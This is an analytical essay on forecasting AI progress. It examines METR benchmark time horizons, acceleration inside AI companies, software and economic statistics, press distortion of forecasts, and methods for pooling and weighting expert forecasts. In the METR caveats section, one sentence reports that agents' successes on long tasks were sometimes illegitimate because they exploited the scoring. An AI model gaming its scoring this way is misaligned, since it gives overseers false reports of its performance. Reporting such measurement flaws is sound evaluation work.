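The length of task that agents complete half the time grew nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark, while the length they complete reliably hardly changed. Naam and the forecasters he criticises could therefore both cite the same company as evidence. On METR's tasks, both lengths have grown at very similar rates, as Metavert notes, so a forecaster who knew only the benchmark would have had no reason to expect them to grow at different rates.

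The 80% row is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those behind the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely change. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure and this one is unadjusted. Still, slow growth in reliability would make sense if many failures on short tasks come from unclear requests or missing background, which longer benchmark tasks wouldn't reveal.

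### METR's caveats and its tests of messier work

METR (2026) listed many of these problems in January, ten months before Naam's essay. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks. To avoid overstating real performance, METR would have to create more realistic tasks than the companies use. Different ways of timing people could also change a model's time horizon by more than 25%.

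The original 2025 paper scored tasks for "messiness", meaning features of hard real work that its test tasks mostly lacked. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes several from METR's own list: the tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have penalties for mistakes. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. This is a good argument about the level of AI capability in early 2025 but a weaker one about growth, because the paper found no sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier half.

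Success on a long benchmark task can also be misleading. Metavert reports that METR found at least 16% of successful runs on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, for instance because the agent had exploited the scoring. If a model appears to solve half of such tasks, the true figure may be 42% or less.

In METR's November tests of open-ended work, Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed these tests and wasn't surprised by the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a similar experiment he took part in. Its organisers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' original authors reviewed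 the results and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them because of poor data, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But a test with a single right answer wouldn't show whether agents give up good ideas too early, as they did here.

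Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains why benchmarks reflect practical work less well as tasks get longer. At work, tasks depend on one another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. A benchmark can leave these complications out of a ten-minute task without losing much, but they make up most of a month's work.

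Benchmarks can understate practical ability too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the programs through which most engineers use them, and credits those programs with much of the improvement between April and December 2025. Naam also acknowledges that *AI 2027* recognized that hours of work on a benchmark are not equivalent to hours of work in an office.

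### Acceleration inside AI companies

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before is the best evidence against the view that Naam's figures show weak AI. If Anthropic's agents were of little use on real work, its progress shouldn't have sped up without some other cause. Zvi quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be right, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. The acceleration would then be real, but AI would account for less of it.

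*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October. Based on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, the company saw no significant acceleration of AI research overall. Its index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference could be due to chance. AI wrote more than three-quarters of the company's production code, but people handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April.

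Gains in staff productivity are also hard to convert into estimates of research progress. Anthropic estimated this year that overall progress would double only if AI helped its staff about ten times as much as it did at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and argues that making researchers 40 times faster would much more than double progress. Because the conversion is so disputed, a company's survey of its own staff can't settle how fast AI will improve.

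Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with little work done entirely on its own. This helps to explain how agents that fail so often can be worth so much. Suppose that a task would take a researcher a time $T$, that the agent succeeds with probability $s$, and that briefing it and checking the result takes a time $c$. On average the researcher saves

$$sT - c$$

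On a three-hour task that takes 20 minutes to brief and check, an agent saves an average of 21 minutes at March's success rate of 23% and 63 minutes at October's 46%. The saving triples when the success rate doubles, and an agent can be useful well below 80% reliability. This assumes the researcher notices every failure, which is plausible when a program crashes but much less so when an analysis is subtly wrong.

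OpenAI's researchers behave as if the savings are large. In October, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Two separate survey questions asked staff how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power. Both questions were hypothetical, so staff did not have to make either cut.

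METR has also compared agents and people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models may do better, but with horizons in this range, AI could take over many small improvements in a research project but few large ones.

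### From code to finished software

Programming is the best field for comparing AI test scores with practical output, because models score highly on programming tests and every step of the work leaves a record. A developer writes code and proposes the change in a pull request. A colleague reviews it, the team releases a new version, and people decide whether to use it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise. This is solid evidence that AI can increase the volume of accepted code, although developers under such an order can also raise their count by splitting one change into two pull requests.

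Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further along the chain. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that in their study AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. A simple model of a bottleneck gives about the same result. If coding makes up a share $c$ of the work behind a release and becomes $k$ times as fast, releases increase by a factor of

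$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

With $c = 0.36$ and $k = 2.8$, that is 1.30. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56% unless AI also sped up design, review and testing. The 36% share was chosen to fit, and "activity" is only a stand-in for speed, so the calculation shows a possible explanation but doesn't prove it. Still, it suggests that a forecast of coding ability can't be turned directly into a forecast of software releases.

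Google's figures follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts AI's share of new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in 2026. One complex conversion of old code took a sixth of the time such work took a year earlier. That result is impressive, but the task had a clear end and Google chose it as an example, so it is little evidence of how much time AI saves on the average project.

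### Firms, national statistics and revenue

The effect is weaker still at the level of whole firms. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, rising to over 60% in computing and publishing. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 16% of employees use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 37% of companies report any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than the year before.

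Slow productivity growth is only weak evidence that AI has little practical use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that American output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". At the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, AI assisted with 5.7% of American work hours. If it cut the time needed for that work by a quarter, output per hour would be about 1.4% higher, a gain of roughly half a percent a year. That is worth a great deal of money, but ordinary variation in the statistics could easily hide it.

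Revenue, by contrast, suggests that customers find AI useful. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026, to 100 billion dollars a year. Few products have ever grown so fast from such a base, and customers who found AI useless would have stopped paying. But revenue also reflects what buyers hope to get, and some of it comes from firms that are still experimenting. It is also easier to reconcile with the flat national figures than it first seems, because 100 billion dollars is only about 0.3% of American output. Spending is probably very uneven as well. At OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile used nearly ten times as much AI as the median researcher. If customers are similar, a minority of heavy users could account for most of the revenue while the typical firm sees no change in its profit.

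### Which forecast for which plan

The success rate that matters depends on what a failure costs. An attacker who breaks into computer networks can try again, and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

which is 88% for 20 attempts at 10% each. (It is lower if the same obstacle defeats every attempt, as often happens when a model retries one task, and attackers get around this by trying many targets.) An agency responsible for cyber defence should therefore plan from benchmark trends at 50% success or less, and Naam's 16 minutes should hardly reassure it. Security tasks also tend to have a clear test of success, since the intruder either gets in or doesn't.

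An office that wants to replace staff faces the opposite problem. If a payroll procedure has ten steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole procedure correctly only 60% of the time unless somebody checks the work. Even the 80% horizon on real work is a generous measure for this purpose. Benchmark forecasts are mostly useful as a sign of what might become possible in a few years.

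| Planning question | Forecast or data to consult first |
|---|---|
| When could AI break into well-defended networks? | Trends on security benchmarks, at 50% success or less |
| When might AI research speed up sharply? | Measurements inside AI companies, checked by outsiders |
| Which office tasks can AI take over next year? | Success rates on that office's own tasks, by type |
| How many programmers should a country train? | Studies of finished software, and hiring figures |
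| How will AI affect wages and tax receipts? | Employment and productivity statistics, with AI revenue as an early sign |

An organisation can collect the third kind of data itself. It could take 200 tasks that its staff have recently finished, record how long each one took an experienced employee, and give the same tasks to an AI agent. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the measured rate will usually be within six percentage points of it. Rerunning the same tasks every six months would avoid the problem that makes OpenAI's figures hard to interpret, because the mix of tasks would stay fixed while the models changed. The organisation would have to keep the tasks private, so that no developer could train on them, and add harder ones before the agents could do them all.

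## What the press does to a forecast

An organisation that has not tested AI on its own tasks has to rely on other people's forecasts, which it usually hears about through the news. News reports often leave out some of the information needed to use a forecast: the interval around the number, the condition it depends on, the definition of the event, the date, or the forecasters' track record.

### From the survey to the headline

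The Forecasting Research Institute published the first report of LEAP, its expert panel, in November 2025. Gizmodo's article about the report contrasted the average expert's views with those of the leaders of big technology companies. The article's main number was the 23% that the panel assigned to a scenario of rapid AI progress.

| | What the panel was asked or answered | What Gizmodo told readers |
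|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of panellists who will pick the "rapid" scenario as the best match, 23% on average | A 23% chance of the scenario "actually happening" |
| Definition | A list of things that AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them | Superintelligence |
| Date | End of 2030 | The company leaders' own timeline |
| Spread | Wide disagreement between experts | "The average expert" |
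| Record | Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI before | The same |

The error in the first row came from the institute, not Gizmodo. The institute had described the 23% as a chance and corrected the wording only later. Even the corrected sentence may mislead. The question was three and a half pages long, and titotal reports in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that one superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering a different question. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so rewording the result can't show what the panel believed.

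The change of date matters too. Dario Amodei had named 2026 or 2027 and Elon Musk the end of 2025, so a probability for the end of 2030 is too high to apply to their earlier dates, assuming that they meant the same kind of system. The article also states that most experts disagreed with a fast timeline, but an average doesn't show how many did. *Introducing LEAP* reports the spread of answers to another question, whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

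Gizmodo accurately reported that in 2022 experts had expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035, and that it had happened in July 2025. A reader who remembered only this track record would probably have been better prepared for 2026 than one who remembered the 23% figure.

A single survey can also produce nearly opposite headlines. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public for an overall forecast and for others that assumed a particular pace of AI progress up to 2030. The median overall forecast had the American economy growing by 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run projections. The share of adults in the labour force would fall slightly, about as much as demographic change would suggest. If AI surpassed people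 at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a labour force share of 55% by 2050, down from 62%. Experts attributed about half of that fall to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs.

Chivers (2026) opened *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, an item for the news site Semafor, by saying that economists predict "significant job losses". That forecast assumes rapid progress, a condition he added two sentences later with the words "under the fastest scenarios". He did not mention 2050. His headline is right about growth, since the survey points to higher growth with or without rapid progress. InvestmentNews based its headline, *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), on the all-things-considered forecast. The New York Times reported that most economists still saw little evidence of disruption to jobs (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger),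 but its headline ended with "but Not Anymore".

To use a conditional forecast in a plan, one has to weight it by the chance of its condition. If $J$ is the number of jobs lost to AI, then

$$E[J] = P(\text{rapid})\,E[J \mid \text{rapid}] + P(\text{not rapid})\,E[J \mid \text{not rapid}]$$

A ministry that gives rapid progress a 15% probability should count 1.5 million of the 10 million jobs, plus whatever it expects from slower progress. In the same survey, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. This result matters more to the ministry than either headline, and it means that news of a better model should change a forecast of capability much more than a forecast of employment.

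### What content analyses found

A few articles can't show what coverage is like in general, so media researchers sort large sets of articles by tone, subject and source, a method called content analysis. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published online between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables and agreed closely in a test on part of the set.

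Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. But few journalists wrote of revolutions and breakthroughs, and more of them wrote about AI falling short of earlier promises. Over half the articles mentioned technical shortcomings, nine in ten were mainly about the present, and only five raised the fear of mass job losses. The tone depended heavily on whom the journalist quoted:

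| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" covers university researchers describing their own systems as well as companies. Four in five articles quoted at least one invested person. The choice of subject probably explains part of the pattern, because an article about a new product is likely both to quote its maker and to describe its uses. Journalists can still add their own criticism when they quote only invested people, as Vicsek and colleagues found. Among such articles, 38% of those in the New York Times stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

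All of these articles appeared before ChatGPT was released, when the three papers were writing less about AI than in 2019. A study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* covers the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* up to September 2023, ten months after the release. It also found more critical coverage than people had assumed.

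A much larger study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), collected 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models summarised the moral of each article in a sentence, reduced it to a few keywords, and labelled the tone as positive, neutral or negative. Human readers checked the keywords for 100 articles and found most of them relevant.

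North American articles about AI focused more on risk, greed and bias, and less on progress and cooperation, than articles from elsewhere. They were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. Adjusting for tone reduced that gap to 5.0 points, which suggests that about two-thirds of it reflects how negative North American news is in general. The adjustment may remove too much, because articles that warn about AI tend to count as both cautionary and negative, so holding tone constant also removes some real concern about AI. Comparing AI with other subjects avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, since 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of those about something else.

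The dangers readers hear about also depend on the news outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning American outlets reported most often on malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones reported most often on social, economic and environmental harm. If a security agency read only one side and a labour ministry only the other, they could form quite different ideas of what experts worry about.

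### Why critics still call the coverage uncritical

In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon complains that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny and concentrate on big model releases. The journalism professor Marisa Porto adds that they rarely check later whether a product worked or anyone adopted it. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

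Both accounts can be true, because an article can be gloomy and credulous at once. If a company leader predicts that AI will wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs and a newspaper reports this with alarm, a content analysis will count the article as cautionary, but Simon could still object that nobody had checked the claim. Articles also vary a good deal around the average. In the sample of Vicsek and colleagues, a quarter of the articles quoted only people with a stake in the product, and those articles were mostly favourable even though the coverage as a whole was restrained.

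None of these content analyses measured whether the articles were accurate, so a newspaper's tone is a poor guide for planners judging whether its reports of forecasts are reliable. The lack of follow-up is a bigger problem than tone, because readers see predictions when they are made but seldom see the results.

### "Hitting a wall" in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that AI companies were gaining less from building larger models. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson summarised the evidence in a column, also published in the Taipei Times. OpenAI's next model, Orion, was reportedly not much better at coding than GPT-4, Google's Gemini was improving only incrementally, and Anthropic was late with a new version of Claude. Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who had popularised the idea that bigger models are better, told Reuters that the gains had levelled off. Executives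 at all three companies denied that progress was stalling, but Olson dismissed their denials as what they would be expected to say.

The reports concerned unreleased models, so outsiders couldn't check them. They were probably right about the method they described, since the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by only 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The mistake was to extend this conclusion to AI as a whole, as Marcus also did. Olson mentioned OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1, but still expected a pause. She told readers that businesses could use the pause to reorganise their work and regulators could use it to design better rules.

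Progress had not paused when the articles about a wall appeared. It had more than doubled in speed two months earlier, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the index has risen by about 14 points a year since then. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which solved about 72% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. According to *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an essay by a freelance journalist, the best score a year earlier had been 4.4%, yet most big news sites did not mention o3. The next day, headlines in the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggested that AI was slowing down. The journalist had also predicted, in June 2024, that the next generation of models would disappoint. He suggests that the public missed the change because it came in fields such as graduate-level science and programming, while everyday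 chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many reviewers were disappointed and asked again whether progress had stalled, and some forecasters moved their predicted dates later. The disappointment came largely from first impressions and the contrast with OpenAI's promises, and measurements gave it very little support. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch index, up from 142.7 for o1 eight months earlier. At 14 points a year, the expected score was about 152, and a two-point shortfall is within the index's margin of error. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had also announced its Mathematical Olympiad result from an experimental model, so it already had a model that was better than GPT-5 at mathematics.

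Progress then sped up. Fifteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5 on the index, a rise of about 19 points a year.

People who judge progress by comparing each new model with the last one can easily misread its pace, because the improvement they see is roughly

$$\text{step} = \text{rate of progress} \times \text{time between releases}$$

Each new model can look less impressive than the last even while progress becomes twice as fast, if companies release models closer together. Nearly three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which at 6 points a year is a gain of about 17 points. OpenAI announced o3 about three and a half months after its predecessor, which at 14 points a year is a gain of only 4. A planner can avoid this problem by comparing the best model now with the best one a year ago, whatever the companies have called them.

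### The 95% of pilots that "failed"

Also in August 2025, Fortune reported that, according to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Forbes, Axios, The Hill and the Harvard Business Review repeated the figure. Wiblin (2026) went back to the original report, which contains the following numbers about AI tools made for a particular company or task:

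- 60% of the organisations had looked into such tools.
- 20% had run a pilot.
- 5% had put a tool into use successfully.

The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that had never run a pilot and could not have failed at one. The success rate among those that had is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{pilot}) = \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{pilot})} = \frac{0.05}{0.20} = 25\%$$

Success also required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a project that broke even, or needed a year, counted as a failure. The most common obstacle was that organisations were unwilling to adopt new tools. Meanwhile, staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used general tools such as ChatGPT for work. These findings concern adoption, and the pilots used 2024 models, yet commentators cited the 95% figure as evidence that AI itself was overhyped.

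The corrected figure is hardly more useful. Fortune described a study of 150 interviews and 350 employees, but Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. The 5% seems to come from the interviews alone, so it would represent two or three companies. If three out of ten pilots succeeded, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Wiblin calls a 25% success rate "very impressive" but concludes that the study is too weak for anyone to learn anything new about AI from it.

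The report's four authors were all developing or selling AI agent systems, the kind of product it recommends as the remedy, and they did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. When the article spread, journalists could get the report only by filling in a form and explaining why they wanted it. Technology shares fell, and Wiblin believes the figure contributed. Nobody can say by how much, since investors were also reading about GPT-5 that month. He published his own correction six months later, in February 2026, and says Fortune never corrected the sample size.

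As with LEAP, the error began with the researchers, who described their own graph as showing a 95% failure rate. A journalist who checked the headline against the report's text would have found that the text supported it.

### Whether the most quoted experts are the most accurate

Journalists also decide which forecasters the public hears. The best-known evidence on how well this works comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock began the research after noticing in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as rising, falling or staying about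 the same. Tetlock scored the forecasts against what happened and compared them with simple rules.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that the experts the media consulted most were less accurate and more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. He suggested that people who explain everything with one big idea make bold, simple statements, which suit a broadcast better than the qualified judgements of people who draw on many ideas.

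Selection for boldness is enough to make coverage less accurate, even if everyone knows the same amount. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening. An expert who says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 95% can expect

$$(0.95-0.70)^2 + 0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.27$$

which is worse. If an editor prefers the second expert because 95% makes a clearer story, readers get the less accurate forecast.

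This mechanism should work for AI much as it does for politics, but Tetlock's result may not carry over. In the politics and economics of his period, a bold forecast of change was usually less accurate than a forecast of "no change". In AI, "no change" has been one of the worst forecasts available. Company leaders are among the most quoted people in the field, yet Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, while most less prominent groups expected too little progress. Tetlock's finding is also an average over many people, so it can't show that a particular famous forecaster is wrong. The safest course is to treat fame as no evidence either way, widen the forecast intervals of anyone who sounds very sure, and look up the person's record.

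### Recovering the forecast from an article

1. Find the original study or statement, and in it the exact question or the table behind the number. A summary is not enough, as LEAP and the 95% figure show.
2. Write the forecast as one sentence with a quantity, a date, and a probability or interval. If the original lacks these as well, use the article as an argument and take no number from it.
3. Look for an "if", and weight the number by the chance of that condition.
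4. Check what each percentage is a percentage of, and how many cases it comes from.
5. Decide whether the claim concerns capability, adoption or economic effect, and whether it covers all of AI or only one method.
6. Note who supplied the claim, what they gain from it, and how their earlier forecasts turned out.
7. Look for measurements newer than the forecast.

Gizmodo's article on LEAP also reports that experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* gives this as the median expert's forecast, for generative AI only, compared with about 4.1% in November 2024. The public's median forecast was 10%. These are unconditional forecasts of adoption. The newest measurement is 5.7%, for the end of 2025. Reaching 18% five years later would take growth of about 26% a year. The share grew by about 39% in 2025, so the experts' forecast allows for a considerable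 slowdown.

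## Combining arguments and numbers into one estimate

A planner who traces several forecasts to their sources will usually find that they disagree. Suppose a ministry wants to know how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will complete at least 80% of a private set of week-long office projects without help. A sceptical commentator has called this very unlikely, which the ministry takes to mean 5%. An expert panel's median estimate is 15%, and a forecast that extends a measured trend gives 45%. These figures are invented, but gaps this wide are common.

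### Three ways to pool

Pooling means combining several probability forecasts into one. The simplest way is to take the mean:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{5\% + 15\% + 45\%}{3} = 21.7\%$$

The median is the middle forecast, 15%. The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The ministry turns each probability into odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplies them and takes the $n$th root:

$$O = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n} = (0.053 \times 0.176 \times 0.818)^{1/3} = 0.197$$

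Converted back with $O/(1+O)$, this gives 16.4%. Averaging the forecasts in log-odds gives the same answer. The methods react very differently when one source changes:

| Method (author's arithmetic) | 5%, 15%, 45% | Commentator at 0.1% | Trend at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.7% | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Median | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16.4% | 5.0% | 30.4% |

The mean of the sources' probabilities is exactly right if one source is well informed, the others add nothing to it, and the planner can't tell which source is the informed one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues this, and also that only the mean keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. A ministry that had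 split its question into "by 2028", "2029 to 2032" and "later" could likewise get probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

The geometric mean gives more influence to very confident forecasts, which helps if people are confident because they know more. A commenter on the same essay simulated experts who looked at a developing situation at different times. Those who looked last tended to have the most extreme forecasts and the best information, so averaging in log-odds did better than the plain mean. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) also show, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, that when sources share the same starting beliefs, geometric pooling can match a full Bayesian calculation, which the plain mean can do only in trivial cases.

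The median limits the effect of outliers, which is useful with 169 forecasters, and in the 2022 tournament it was much more accurate than a typical participant. But taking the median of only three sources just means adopting the panel's forecast and ignoring the other two.

On about 850 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the plain mean had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.122, 0.121 and 0.116. With this weighting, even the plain mean beat the unweighted geometric mean of odds, so a planner gains more from favoring recent forecasts than from choosing among these formulas.

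An outlier may be a mistake or the only informed estimate, and no formula can be used to determine which. Another commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is 1%, which is far too high. Someone replied with the opposite case, in which nine people guess how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, while the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus.

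For the ministry, the arithmetic mean is the best starting point. The commentator never gave a number, and if the ministry had read "very unlikely" as 0.1% instead of 5%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 16.4% to 5.0%. The estimate shouldn't depend that much on a guess about what a phrase means. The geometric mean suits forecasters who state their own probabilities and whose past forecasts show that they mean them.

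### Extremising

If three advisers each say 75%, the best combined forecast may be higher than 75%. *Aggregating Forecasts* explains this as Bayesian updating. Starting from even odds, an adviser who reaches 75% has found evidence worth 3 to 1. If the three found different evidence, their odds multiply to 27 to 1, or 96%. If they all read the same report, the combined forecast is still 75%.

Forecasters often allow for this by extremising, which means raising the pooled odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

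$$O_{\text{ext}} = O^{\,a}$$

Extremising with $a = 1.5$ lowers the ministry's 16.4% to 8.0%. This would be a mistake if all three sources are too low for the same reason, as most forecasts of AI progress have been. If the true chance were 40%, the extremised forecast would be 32 points too low instead of 24, and the avoidable part of its expected Brier score would rise from 0.056 to 0.102.

The formula also assumes that everyone started from even odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how much this matters with two experts who both say 25% after finding independent evidence. If they started from 50%, the combined answer is 10%. If they started from 10%, it is 50%. To allow for a different starting point, an analyst can extremise away from the prior probability $p_0$:

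$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{ext}}) = \text{logit}(p_0) + a\,\left[\text{logit}(p) - \text{logit}(p_0)\right]$$

If the ministry thinks 10% was a reasonable starting point, applying the same power of 1.5 raises its forecast from 16.4% to 20.7%. The ministry should leave out this adjustment because its direction depends on a starting point that nobody has stated, and because the sources share much of their evidence.

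### Weighting sources by their record

The best-tested way to give better forecasters more weight is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how it works:

1. Each expert gives a low, middle and high value (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) for the questions of interest. They do the same for about ten calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.
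2. The analyst calculates each expert's statistical accuracy, which is the chance that a well-calibrated person would do at least this badly through bad luck. With ten 90% ranges, that chance is 7% for three or more misses, 1% for four or more and 0.2% for five or more.
3. Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Accuracy varies between experts by factors of thousands and information only by about three, so nobody can make up for poor calibration with narrow ranges.
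5. Experts below a cutoff for accuracy get no weight. The others get weight in proportion to their scores, and the analyst averages their probability distributions.
6. The analyst scores the combined forecast on the calibration questions too, next to one that weights everybody equally.

In one application, nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species in the Great Lakes and answered 13 calibration questions. Seven had accuracy scores below 0.001 and got no weight. The other two, who scored 0.45 and 0.10, got 65% and 35% of the weight. The weighted combination had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for equal weights. The median estimates were similar, but the equal-weight ranges were a third wider on average.

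Colson and Cooke report on 33 studies in which analysts weighted experts by their performance on some calibration questions and tested those weights on others. The performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. Analysts could not test the weights on the questions of interest, because nobody had learned the answers. Reputation was a poor substitute for testing, since experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications but not with accuracy.

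How analysts average the ranges also affects the combined estimate. Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone between 2027 and 2029 and another expects it between 2035 and 2045. Averaging the end points gives 2031 to 2037, but neither forecaster expects the milestone during most of that period. Averaging the distributions keeps both forecasters' periods as possibilities. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of equally weighted distributions reduced prediction error by 29% compared with averaging the experts' medians, and that weighting the experts by performance raised the reduction to 43%.

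AI forecasting has too few resolved questions for strong weights. The four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament were worth about 1.6 independent questions. A cautious planner can mix a source's record-based weight $r_i$ with an equal share for each of $m$ sources:

$$w_i = \frac{n}{n+k}\,r_i + \frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{1}{m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent resolved questions, and $k$ is the number the planner would want before trusting the record as much as equal weights. With $n = 1.6$ and $k = 10$, even if the record supported giving the trend line all the weight, its share would rise only from 33% to 43%, and the ministry's mean from 21.7% to 24.9%.

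A ministry can collect a better record fairly quickly by asking its advisers for 90% ranges on ten quantities due for publication within three months, such as benchmark scores, company revenue, chip shipments and survey results on AI use. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, on which experts do no better than anyone else. The commentator would have to agree to give ranges, and a refusal would be a reason to give their forecasts less weight.

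### Correcting for past bias

If a source has usually been too low, a planner can shift its forecast up by an amount $b$ in log-odds:

$$\text{logit}(p') = \text{logit}(p) + b$$

Planners can correct dates in the same way, by allowing six to 18 months for what company leaders promise in six. Raising the panel's 15% by 0.5 in log-odds gives 23%, and raising it by 1 gives 32%.

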